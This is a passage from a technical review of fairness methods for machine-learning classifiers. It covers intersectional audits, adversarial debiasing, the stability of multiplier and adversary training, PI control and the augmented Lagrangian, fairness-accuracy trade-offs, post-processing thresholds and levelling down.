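One possible explanation is that the disadvantages mostly add up. If a network misses more hateful tweets by women and more by older authors, it will probably miss the most among older women, and separate constraints on sex and age will help them. Gerrymandering in Kearns and colleagues' sense requires an interaction, in which the effect of one attribute depends on another. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which separates additive effects from interactions in audits of language models, cites work by Kanubala and Valera showing that intersectional fairness measures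 for classifiers respond more to additive bias than to interaction. A large maximum violation is therefore not in itself evidence of gerrymandering.

Another possible explanation is that the model satisfied the constraints on smaller groups in the training data but not in new texts. The paper does not report constraint violations on the training data, so it is harder to distinguish between these explanations.

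### Small groups and missing comparisons

The maximum over 80 groups is a noisy measure. If the true positive rate is 0.80 and a group has 20 hateful tweets in the test set, that group's measured rate has a standard error of 0.09. With many such groups, some would probably deviate by more than 0.135 even if the network treated them all equally. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so small differences in the table could also be due to chance.

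The biographies have only eight groups, but some are tiny. Nurses from less wealthy countries make up 2.5% of all nurses, or at most 135 people in the test set. If sex and country are unrelated, no more than about 18 of them are men. If "nurse" is the positive class, one man's result changes this group's rate by more than 5 percentage points.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shortage for a different pair of jobs in the same collection of biographies. Its training data contained 13,064 male attorneys but only 173 male paralegals, so the researchers used a language model to change the gender in existing biographies. Small groups make both measurement and training harder. Google Research warns that constraints on rare groups produce noisy gradients and very slow convergence, and recommends a separate dataset for each such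 group.

Both tasks have only two classes, and the study measures only true positive rates. For hate speech, this leaves out harmless posts that a network wrongly flags. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes these errors as a systematic problem for neutral or anti-racist content that mentions protected groups. The study's baselines also include no attribute adversary, so the results cannot show which kind of second player works better on text.

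### An adversary on the same tweets

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) filled part of this gap in *Fair Without Leveling Down*. They used the same tweets and the same four attributes, and compared an attribute adversary with the multi-attribute version of INLP. They also included FairGrad, which adjusts each group's weight during training according to how fairly the model treats that group. This makes it the method in the comparison closest to a multiplier player. They used each method to train a small network on fixed BERT vectors and averaged the results over five runs.

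The researchers tuned the models separately for true positive rates and false positive rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful tweets and the accuracy on harmless ones.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, tuned for true positives | Worst group's true positive rate | Balanced accuracy, tuned for false positives | Worst group's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 79% | 77% | 81% | 47% |
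| Attribute adversary | 76% | 81% | 80% | 46% |
| FairGrad | 76% | 78% | 79% | 51% |
| Multi-attribute INLP | 67% | 38% | 67% | 38% |

The adversary increased the share of hateful tweets detected in the worst-served group by 4 points, but this is about as large as the variation between runs, and it hardly changed the false positives. INLP made the true positive rate much worse. It looks better in the last column, but that result varied by 18 points between runs and came with a large loss of accuracy. Both methods did poorly here, though they were tuned to equalise the groups rather than help the worst one.

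In a separate experiment, Maheshwari and colleagues added protected attributes one at a time and tuned each method for the worst-served group. The methods usually helped or made little difference with one or two attributes, but with three or more, most did no better than a model without debiasing. The researchers attribute the worst-served group's poorer results to the shrinking number of training examples in each group.

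Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues therefore created more examples in their next study, *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024). They built artificial text vectors for a small group from the larger groups that contain it. For African-American men under 45, these larger groups are African-American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. A learned formula combines one vector from each, and training adjusts the formula until the results resemble the vectors of real members of the small group.

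On the tweets, this lowered the worst group's false positive rate from 46% to 36% with no loss of balanced accuracy, while the rate with an attribute adversary was 48%. But the structure of the groups may not explain the improvement, because vectors built from unrelated groups did almost as well on the study's combined measure of unfairness. They scored 0.29, compared with 0.27 for this method and 0.46 for the model with no debiasing.

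### Adversary against auditor, and more classes

None of these comparisons on tweets includes a multiplier player. Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, compared an attribute adversary with Kearns and colleagues' auditor on intersectional groups, but they used tabular data on law students and incomes, not text. The adversary was slightly less accurate at similar levels of fairness. The researchers suggest that adversaries work best with binary attributes and need more tuning for several attributes with many values. Both methods were baselines for a competing proposal, and some groups were again very small. The law school data contain only 17 men of "other" race who failed the bar exam.

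For tasks with more than two classes, *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) gave the adversary the true label along with the representation. This achieved a better trade-off between performance and fairness than an ordinary adversary, both on tweets and on biographies with many professions and a protected attribute with several values.

Lalor and colleagues covered more tasks (ten), including hate speech, personality and health literacy. They tested methods that debias a language model's representations before or during training for a task. Disparities by gender alone were 5–10% or less on most tasks, but unfairness was often 20–50% higher for intersectional groups. Debiasing BERT and the similar model RoBERTa helped only slightly, which is unsurprising, since the methods used on these models targeted gender and used no information about the other attributes.

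### Recent work on language models

Much of the recent work tests general language models instead of training classifiers. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to add a second attribute, such as "young", to the person described in items from existing bias tests. The tested model must then recognise a stereotype, choose the less biased answer, continue a text or hold a conversation. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) argues that reducing one targeted bias can worsen others, which is a reason to test attributes beyond those used in training.

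*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) also uses a multiplier player, in this case to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. The method learns a multiplier for each fairness constraint. The paper specifies that it uses a proxy Lagrangian, whereas Subramanian and colleagues do not state which version of the game they use. In one test with prompts that mention demographic groups, answers selected using the fair reward model were less toxic than answers taken directly from the language model. The experiments impose one type of fairness constraint at a time.

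Most of these training methods require each person's protected attributes. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement for a classifier that predicts whether an answer on the website Stack Exchange is helpful. It uses the profile text of each answer's author to find directions to delete from the representation, and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. Without that control, a smaller gap between groups could simply reflect a general loss of information.

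## Why training oscillates or diverges, and what steadies it

A fairness game can have an equilibrium that gradient training never reaches, because each player's step changes what the other player should do. The simplest example has the payoff xy. One player chooses x to minimise it, the other chooses y to maximise it, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

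(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, every step multiplies the distance by √1.01, so after 100 steps it has grown by a factor of about 1.64. A smaller step size slows this spiral but does not stop it.

The players can also take turns, with y responding to the new x. Then x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the players move around an ellipse, no longer diverging but not converging either. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, their distance from the equilibrium stays within 3% of its initial value.

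Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, give both results for the general version of this game, in which x and y are vectors. They also study payoffs that curve upwards for the minimiser and downwards for the maximiser. Both kinds of update can converge on these payoffs, but the number of rounds that simultaneous steps need grows with κ², where κ measures how uneven the curvature is. Near the equilibrium, the number that alternating steps need grows only with κ.

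### An adversary that lags behind

In a fairness game, x could be men's average score minus women's, and y the weight the adversary gives to a high score as a sign that the person is a man. While y is positive, the predictor lowers x. When x reaches zero, y is still positive, so the predictor keeps lowering x until women score higher. The adversary then makes y negative, and the process repeats in the opposite direction. The direction of the final bias therefore depends on when training stops, which may be why two nearly identical Fairlearn scripts produced one model that favoured women and another that favoured men.

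Adversarial training can also give unpredictable results across repeated runs. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports that, on the Adult dataset, the equalized-odds gap had a standard deviation across runs of 8.6 percentage points with an adversary and less than 1.2 with either of two direct penalties.

Most adversaries train on log loss, which penalises confident wrong guesses. Near the equilibrium, this penalty acts like an extra term in the payoff, for example −y²/2, which makes the payoff xy − y²/2. The adversary's best response is now y = x. If it always played this, the predictor would face the payoff x²/2 and would move x to zero. Giving the adversary several steps for each predictor step, or a higher learning rate, keeps it closer to this best response. In this small game, with simultaneous steps, the oscillation disappears once the adversary's learning rate is at least four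 times the predictor's.

That threshold depends on the payoff, so it is not a general rule. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) sets the adversary's learning rate to 0.0005, five times the encoder's 0.0001. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that separate step sizes do not improve the worst-case rate of simultaneous updates. Edwards and Storkey also found that a stronger adversary can leave the encoder with weak gradients. The case for both remedies in fairness training seems to rest more on this kind of reasoning than on controlled comparisons.

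Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, studied the instability of gradient reversal, which updates all the networks simultaneously. Near an equilibrium, the motion combines a pull inwards, of strength a, with a rotation of speed b. A step of size η multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηa)² + (ηb)², which is less than 1 only if

η < 2a / (a² + b²).

In one of the paper's examples, a = 3 and b is about 99, so the learning rate must be below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its formula gives.) Without the rotation, the limit would be 0.67.

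Their remedy computes the gradients, takes a trial step, recomputes the gradients there, and then moves from the original point along the average of the two. In the xy game with η = 0.1, 100 such steps increase the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.1%, compared with 64% for ordinary steps.

Acuna and colleagues tested this on networks trained on computer-generated images to classify real photographs. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a more advanced adversarial method, it rose from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third as many steps, each taking less than twice as long. This is good evidence that the optimiser was limiting adversarial training. It is only indirect evidence about fairness training, since the adversary predicted which dataset an image came from and the researchers measured accuracy on the main task.

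### A multiplier that overshoots

A multiplier lags because it accumulates past violations. It rises as long as the predictor violates the constraint, so it peaks just when the predictor first satisfies the constraint. The predictor then keeps shrinking the gap well below the required level, until it has satisfied the constraint for enough rounds to bring the multiplier down. If the multiplier falls too far, the violation returns.

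*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) measured this overshoot in image classifiers allowed at most 30% active weights in each layer. Ordinary multiplier updates left the layers 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit, and the unnecessary loss of capacity reduced accuracy.

They recommend proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard engineering technique for steering a system towards a target. For a violation v, the change in the multiplier at step t is

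κᵢ vₜ + κₚ (vₜ − vₜ₋₁).

The first term is the ordinary update, and the second responds to the trend in v. Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of 5 points in false positive rates, and the actual gap falls from 20 points to 15, so that v falls from 0.15 to 0.10. With κᵢ = 0.1, the ordinary rule raises the multiplier by 0.010. With κₚ = 0.5, the trend term subtracts 0.025, so under PI control the multiplier falls by 0.015 even though the gap is still too large. If the gap had grown to 22 points instead, the ordinary rule would have raised the multiplier by 0.017, and PI control would have raised it by 0.027.

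The xy game shows how κₚ affects convergence when y is the multiplier on the constraint x = 0 and both step sizes are 0.1. Alternating updates circle forever with κₚ = 0, but with κₚ = 1 the swings shrink by about 5% per round and are down to about 0.5% of their original size after 100 rounds.

Momentum carries over part of the previous step, which speeds up ordinary training but has the opposite effect here. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to PI control with a running average and, at the usual positive settings, a negative κₚ. The negative κₚ makes the multiplier rise faster when the violation is already shrinking. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) had similarly found that well-chosen negative momentum, which partly reverses the previous step, makes alternating updates converge on games like xy.

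With PI control, the layers of the image classifiers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Resetting a multiplier to zero as soon as the model satisfies the constraint is simpler and reached 85.3%, but the reset works badly when noise makes the constraint appear satisfied for a moment.

The fairness experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on Adult and required demographic parity for ten groups defined by race and sex. Without constraints, the worst violation was 20 percentage points. Ordinary updates and PI control both reduced it to about 1.7 points, but PI control did so sooner and reached a training accuracy of 92.4% instead of 89%. This version of PI control replaced v in the trend term with a running average. Without the average, noise in the measured rates made the multipliers unstable.

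These results show faster and steadier training, but not a fairer final model. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to new people, because it was measured on the training data. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's unconstrained model reached only 86% on the Adult test set, so a network with 92.4% training accuracy has probably memorised some of its examples.

### The link to the augmented Lagrangian

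PI control is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian, a much older method that adds a squared penalty to the game's payoff. For a constraint v(θ) = 0, the payoff is

T(θ) + λ v(θ) + (c/2) v(θ)².

The predictor's gradient is ∇T + (λ + cv)∇v, so the predictor trains as if the multiplier were λ + cv, which responds immediately to the current violation. A PI-controlled multiplier also includes the current violation, multiplied by κₚ.

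*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that for equality constraints the two methods produce the same sequence of models if c = κₚ and the starting values match. Most fairness constraints are inequalities, such as a gap of at most 5 points. For these, the sequences can differ, but under standard regularity conditions both methods converge to the same local solutions from nearby starting points. Ordinary multiplier updates can miss some of these solutions.

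A larger κₚ damps the oscillation more and makes more solutions reachable. But if κₚ is too large, the squared penalty makes the payoff very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows training. The right value depends on the solution, which nobody knows beforehand, so κₚ still needs tuning.

The equivalence also requires one predictor step for each multiplier step. When the predictor takes several steps between multiplier steps, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly. The fairness experiment on Adult updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data and used a running average, so it falls outside their theorem and supports PI control only empirically.

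Multipliers are easier to steady than attribute adversaries. Alternating updates add almost no computation for a multiplier, because its update needs only the violation that the predictor has already computed, whereas a network adversary may have to process the data again. Damping is also safer in theory for multipliers, because the extra stable points it creates are local solutions of the constrained problem, but in a game between two networks they can be spurious. Sohrabi and colleagues leave the use of PI control for nonlinear players to future work.

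### Fixed penalties or explicit limits

Many methods add the fairness gap to the loss with a fixed weight instead of a multiplier that changes during training. This avoids the oscillation that a second player can cause, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement.

They first argue that the right weight may not exist. In the earlier example, where the predictor minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, every fixed weight leads to 0 or π/2 instead of the solution, π/6. Even the correct multiplier for the solution, 0.58, leads to π/2 when used as a fixed weight. The augmented Lagrangian works because its squared penalty adds upward curvature. At π/6, the ordinary Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.15 and the penalty adds 0.75c, so π/6 becomes a local minimum once c exceeds about 1.54. With PI control and κₚ = 12, training reached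 the solution for this limit and all others tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

The second argument is that penalty weights are hard to tune. A penalty weight sets how much the requirement counts relative to the task loss, but it is hard to predict how far a given weight will push the constrained quantity. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier that had to switch off at least half its weights, and they needed seven training runs to find a penalty weight that met this target without going far past it. In the classification task described earlier, where one class needed an average probability of at least 70%, the learned multiplier met the target with 84% accuracy. The fixed weight that came closest overshot the target, with an average probability of 75%, and its accuracy was 74%.

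The third argument concerns accountability. Raising a permitted gap from 5 points to 10 is a visible change of policy, while lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a soft preference or a quantity with no meaningful threshold, is simple to use, and often gives acceptable results. They also accept that constrained training can be hard, since mini-batches give noisy estimates of the violation, the multipliers may oscillate, and the remedies add hyperparameters to tune. A model may also meet a constraint in training and break it on new data. They reply that penalties share most of these difficulties, which is true of noise and generalisation. But updating a multiplier during training adds a risk of oscillation, so the case for constraints is strongest when a law or policy sets a definite limit.

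The same criticism applies to the weight α of an attribute adversary, which sets a fixed penalty on the information that the output carries about the protected attribute without specifying how much may remain. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) warns that if α is too low, training reduces prediction error but leaves the bias largely in place. Researchers therefore often train models at several weights to trace the trade-off, as in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026). The √t schedule for α does not solve the problem, because it raises the weight even if the model is already fair enough.

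An alternative is to set a limit on the leakage and raise α only while the adversary's success exceeds that limit. The search stage of FRG, the method that tests representations on held-out data, does something similar with the parity gap. However, the limit is only as reliable as the adversary used to measure the leakage.

### A benchmark on US census data

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared constrained methods on data from 17,917 people from Oklahoma. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was race, reduced to white and non-white. The constraint allowed the two groups' average losses to differ by at most 0.005. Unlike an error rate, the loss changes smoothly enough to give a useful gradient.

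They tested four constrained methods:

- The augmented Lagrangian, as described above but estimated from small random samples.
- A smoothed version, which also pulls the network's weights towards a running average of their past values.
- Stochastic Ghost, which solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while respecting the constraints.
- Switching subgradient, which has no multiplier. It takes a step on the constraint if the violation exceeds a tolerance, and on the task loss otherwise.

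The table shows the average and standard deviation on test data over ten runs. The parity gap is the average distance of the groups' positive prediction rates from their mean, and the separation gap is the same quantity among people with the same true outcome. With two groups, this distance is half the difference between their rates.

| Method | Error | Parity gap | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
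| No fairness term | 0.209 ± 0.019 | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 0.155 ± 0.015 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.211 ± 0.019 | 0.091 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.028 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.244 ± 0.007 | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 0.114 ± 0.014 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.223 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.006 | 0.108 ± 0.018 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 ± 0.020 | 0.086 ± 0.024 | 0.123 ± 0.059 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 ± 0.020 | 0.103 ± 0.018 | 0.168 ± 0.036 |

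The smoothed augmented Lagrangian lowered the separation gap from 0.155 to 0.108, while error rose from 0.209 to 0.223. The fall in the gap is much larger than chance variation between runs would explain, but the rise in error is less certain. Stochastic Ghost was far less consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.059 in its separation gap. These figures come from a test set of about 1,800 people, so they may not hold precisely elsewhere.

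The switching subgradient method met the constraint best on the training data, but its separation gap was slightly larger than with no fairness term. Equal average losses evidently do not guarantee equal error rates, so a designer who trains on a smooth substitute for the error rates still has to measure them directly.

The benchmark also supports the argument about tuning. Raising the fixed penalty's weight from 2 to 3 increased the validation loss from 0.421 to 0.539, and a weight of 4 increased it to 0.676, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. The loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 across 12 settings of the two augmented Lagrangian methods. In a second experiment, on five marital-status groups in Virginia, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods. It met every constraint in training but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on test data.

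### Guarantees and newer methods

Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm guaranteed to converge on the general problem, which involves inequality constraints, a loss and constraints that must both be estimated from random samples, and functions that are neither convex nor smooth. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian, for example, is proven to converge only under linear constraints, and a network's fairness constraints are not linear. The software toolkit *humancompatible.train* (2025) comes with the same warning.

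*Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) closes part of this gap. The method scales each multiplier by a factor above 1 when the model violates the constraint and below 1 when it complies, then averages the result with the old value. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the multipliers settle and the network approaches points where the payoff's slope is zero. It does not prove that the final network satisfies the constraints. In the proof, the multipliers settle because their updates shrink quickly, so they may stop growing before they are large enough to enforce the constraints.

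On census income data with six groups defined by sex and marital status, the new method and the smoothed augmented Lagrangian performed almost identically. Both cut the worst violation from 0.210 to 0.002 or less, while the training loss rose from 0.305 to about 0.35. The new method did much better on an image task with 100 classes and 9,900 constraints, where its loss was 0.001 and the augmented Lagrangian's was 4.577. Guessing uniformly among 100 classes gives a loss of 4.605, so the augmented Lagrangian had met the constraints by learning almost nothing. The comparison uses only training data, and on the fairness tasks the new method was tuned over 360 settings and the augmented Lagrangian over 100. The new method's running time hardly depended on the number of constraints and was at most about 1.3 times that of ordinary training with a penalty.

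Bosák and colleagues also give a fairness problem on which every method they consider fails. The network is a single unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If training starts with a negative input, the output is zero and stays zero under any small change in the weights. The task loss and the constraint then both have zero gradient, so the weights never change, however large the multiplier becomes. A large network usually has other active units that continue to train, but the example shows that a general guarantee will need assumptions about the network or its starting point.

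## What fairness costs in accuracy, and which group pays

Even a fairness method that trains stably can make the predictor less accurate. Part of this drop in accuracy follows from the fairness criterion, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. The rest depends on the method, as does how much accuracy each group loses.

### A lower bound under demographic parity

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. For group a, let pₐ be the base rate, qₐ the rate of positive predictions, and eₐ the error rate.

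1. False positives raise qₐ above pₐ and false negatives lower it, so the distance |qₐ − pₐ| is at most the two kinds of error together. Hence eₐ ≥ |qₐ − pₐ|.
2. Demographic parity makes q₀ and q₁ equal. Call the common rate q.
3. Then e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|, by the triangle inequality.

In the Adult test set that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell used, 30.0% of the men and 10.9% of the women earn more than $50,000. Under demographic parity, the error rates for men and women therefore sum to at least 19.1%, so at least one sex has an error rate of 9.5% or more.

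No tighter bound is possible in general. Suppose a model knew everyone's true income and changed only as many answers as parity required. If it predicted a high income for 20% of each sex, it would be wrong about 10.0% of the men and 9.1% of the women, which adds up to exactly 19.1%. The sum is the same at any common rate between 10.9% and 30.0%, but the rate determines how the errors are split between men and women. Because two thirds of the test set are men, overall error is lowest, at 6.4%, when the common rate is 30.0% and every error is a false positive for a woman. A designer who looks only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the rate that puts all the errors on the smaller group.

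If parity holds only approximately, with a gap of Δ between the groups' positive rates, the bound falls to |p₀ − p₁| − Δ. Zhao and Gordon prove a similar result for representations, in which the total variation distance between the groups replaces Δ. In LAFTR, this distance is the best adversary's score, so an encoder that hides sex better lowers the distance and raises the minimum error.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers on a slightly different version of Adult, against an adversary that took the last hidden layer as input. The errors by sex in the table were calculated from the sums and differences they published.

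| Adversary's weight | Error, everyone | Error, men | Error, women | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed five sixths of the parity gap and added only 0.9 points of error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and removed almost none of the remaining gap. Women's error rate rose more than men's at every weight of 1 or more.

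The theorem alone does not explain these losses in accuracy. The base rates in this version of the data differ by 19.7 points, but the ordinary network's two error rates already sum to 27.5 points, so the bound would allow such a network to reach parity without making more mistakes. The bound restricts very accurate models most, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy weaker models lose under parity.

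### Why equalized odds escapes the bound

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so no such bound can apply to that criterion. The second step of the proof fails because equalized odds lets the groups' rates of positive predictions differ. If both groups have true positive rate t and false positive rate f, these rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(t − f), which approaches the difference in base rates, p₀ − p₁, as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

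Equal error rates within each outcome still leave different error rates overall. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, show that under equalized odds the groups' overall error rates differ by

|p₀ − p₁| × |false positive rate − false negative rate|.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's debiased model had false positive rates of about 7% and false negative rates of about 44%. The formula gives 0.191 × 0.37, or 7.1 percentage points, close to the actual difference of 7.3.

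To close this gap as well, Zhao, Coston and colleagues trained a network against two adversaries, one for each true outcome, and gave the two outcomes equal total weight in the task loss. On Adult, the gap between men's and women's error rates fell from about 12 points to almost zero at the highest adversary weight, but the total error rose considerably. On the COMPAS criminal records, where the two outcomes are almost equally common, their method lost the least accuracy of the representation methods they tested.

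### Adversaries and direct penalties

The *Fair Fairness Benchmark* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with simpler ways of changing the training objective. Its 45,079 experiments mainly use 14 collections of tabular data and face images. The methods tested include an attribute adversary that takes predictions as input, the LAFTR model, and several penalties that need no second network. One penalty uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute.

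HSIC gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, although it did less well on images. With most methods, a larger fairness weight reliably produced a fairer model, but the attribute adversary gave scattered results that changing the weight did little to control. LAFTR had the steadiest fairness during training, so adversarial methods are not all equally unstable.

This is strong evidence against using the attribute adversary by default for a single classifier, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned adversary can do, since the benchmark used gradient reversal instead of the projection that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell recommend. Han, Chi and colleagues also found that several popular datasets are poor tests of any fairness method. In one US employment dataset, an ordinary model's positive rates for men and women differed by only 0.6 points.

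The ranking of methods also depends on the fairness criterion. In the *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* experiments on Adult, a penalty that cut the parity gap to 1.3 points left an equalized-odds gap of 20 points. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and found that researchers often confuse uneven performance across groups with predictions that depend on the attribute. They warn that this confusion leads to unfair comparisons between methods that address different problems.

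### Changing the thresholds after training

The simplest alternative to both games is to train the most accurate model available, with no fairness constraint, and then choose a separate cut-off for each group. For example, a lender could approve men who score above 0.6 and women who score above 0.5. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method for equalized odds in 2016, and many later papers report improvements on it.

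*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that two errors explain many of these improvements. Researchers often require exact equality from the adjusted model but allow their own method a small gap, and exact equality reduces accuracy more. They may also compare methods that start from different underlying models, so a new method can look better merely because its scores are more accurate.

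Cruz and Hardt handle the second error with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness and choose the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness, to measure how good its scores are. They then take the model with the best scores and use a linear program to choose new cut-offs for each permitted equalized-odds gap.

One study trained 1,000 models on each of five US census tasks, with race as the protected attribute. The models included neural networks, boosted decision trees, and models trained with Agarwal and colleagues' multiplier game. On every task, the most accurate model, with its cut-offs adjusted, was at least as accurate as any of the 1,000 at every level of fairness, within statistical uncertainty. The multiplier game took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

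The result agrees with theory. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are nearly optimal in squared loss, adjusting its cut-offs gives a nearly optimal fair solution. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on tabular data. But on three of the five tasks, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method, so these methods can still help produce good scores. The study doesn't cover images or text, and it includes no attribute adversary.

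Newer comparisons mostly favour adjustment after training:

- *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies the fairness objectives of training-time methods to a finished model's predictions, and matches the original methods almost exactly.
- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses synthetic data generated under a privacy guarantee. Adjustment after training gave a better balance of fairness and performance than changes to the training data in 73% of 11,088 comparisons. It also beat training-time methods, and tuning two versions of the multiplier game did not change this conclusion.
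- *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* trains a fair model and then adjusts its outputs. The combination usually performs somewhere between the two methods used separately.

In the *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* experiments, however, adjustment after training reached 80.3% accuracy on Adult with an equalized-odds gap of 2.1 points, while the paper's own penalty reached 83.3% with a gap of 2.3. Some of this difference may arise because the adjustment was applied to a weaker model, a problem that unprocessing corrects.

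Adjustment can also widen a gap that was small to begin with. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold method to eight tasks, including lending, healthcare and education. The method reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5. The five failures among the large gaps each reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on held-out data. Four cases are limited evidence about small gaps, but they give some reason to measure the gap before trying to correct it.

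### When the protected attribute is unavailable

Separate cut-offs require the protected attribute for every decision. Zhao, Coston and colleagues rule out threshold adjustment because they assume the attribute is available in training but not afterwards, which they consider common in practice. A lender that does not know an applicant's sex, or may not use it, has to build fairness into the model. This is a good reason to use training-time methods, but it does not justify every use of them. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's census model took sex as an input, so it also needed the protected attribute for every decision.

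A model that is not given the protected attribute must also rely on proxies for it. If parity requires more approvals for women, the model can raise the scores of people whose jobs or family circumstances are more common among women. This benefits some men too and doesn't reach every woman, so it is less precise than setting a separate cut-off for each group.

Separate thresholds for each group also cannot ensure fairness when other organisations will use a learned representation for their own tasks, and they are hard to set for very small intersectional groups. The case for an adversary or a multiplier player is therefore strongest where separate thresholds are unavailable or insufficient.

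### Levelling down

Suppose a screening test detects a disease in 90% of infected men and 80% of infected women. It could reach equal opportunity by raising the women's rate to 90% or by lowering the men's rate to 80%. Both changes reduce the gap to zero, but the second, called levelling down, misses more infected men without helping women.

Most fairness criteria measure only differences between groups, so they cannot distinguish these outcomes. The extreme case is a model that gives everyone the same answer, and *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) calls its fairness meaningless.

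Exact equalized odds can make levelling down unavoidable. Cruz and Hardt explain that both groups must have the same true and false positive rates, and the model must be able to achieve those rates for each group. If the scores are less informative for one group, the other may have to receive worse predictions than its scores allow, sometimes with some of its decisions randomised. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need to randomise.

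*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow and colleagues, 2022) found that fairness methods lowered image classifiers' performance for every group, and most for the best-served one, according to the summary in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The gaps between groups shrank, but even the worst-served group was worse off. One reason may be that a large network fits its training images almost perfectly for every group. Training then shows little of the disparity that appears on new images, so a fairness term mostly interferes with learning.

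On tabular data, Chen, Li and colleagues found instead that fairness methods helped the disadvantaged group and harmed the advantaged group. They tested eight methods, including adversarial debiasing, on 44 tasks built from five datasets and four types of model. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a statistically large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Both effects tended to be larger when fairness improved more.

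They call this pattern zero-sum, referring to the groups rather than the players in a training game. It is a better result than the one Zietlow and colleagues found, because some people gain. But the gains in the zero-sum study include higher rates of favourable predictions, even if some of those predictions are wrong. In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's census test, almost all the additional positive predictions for women were wrong.

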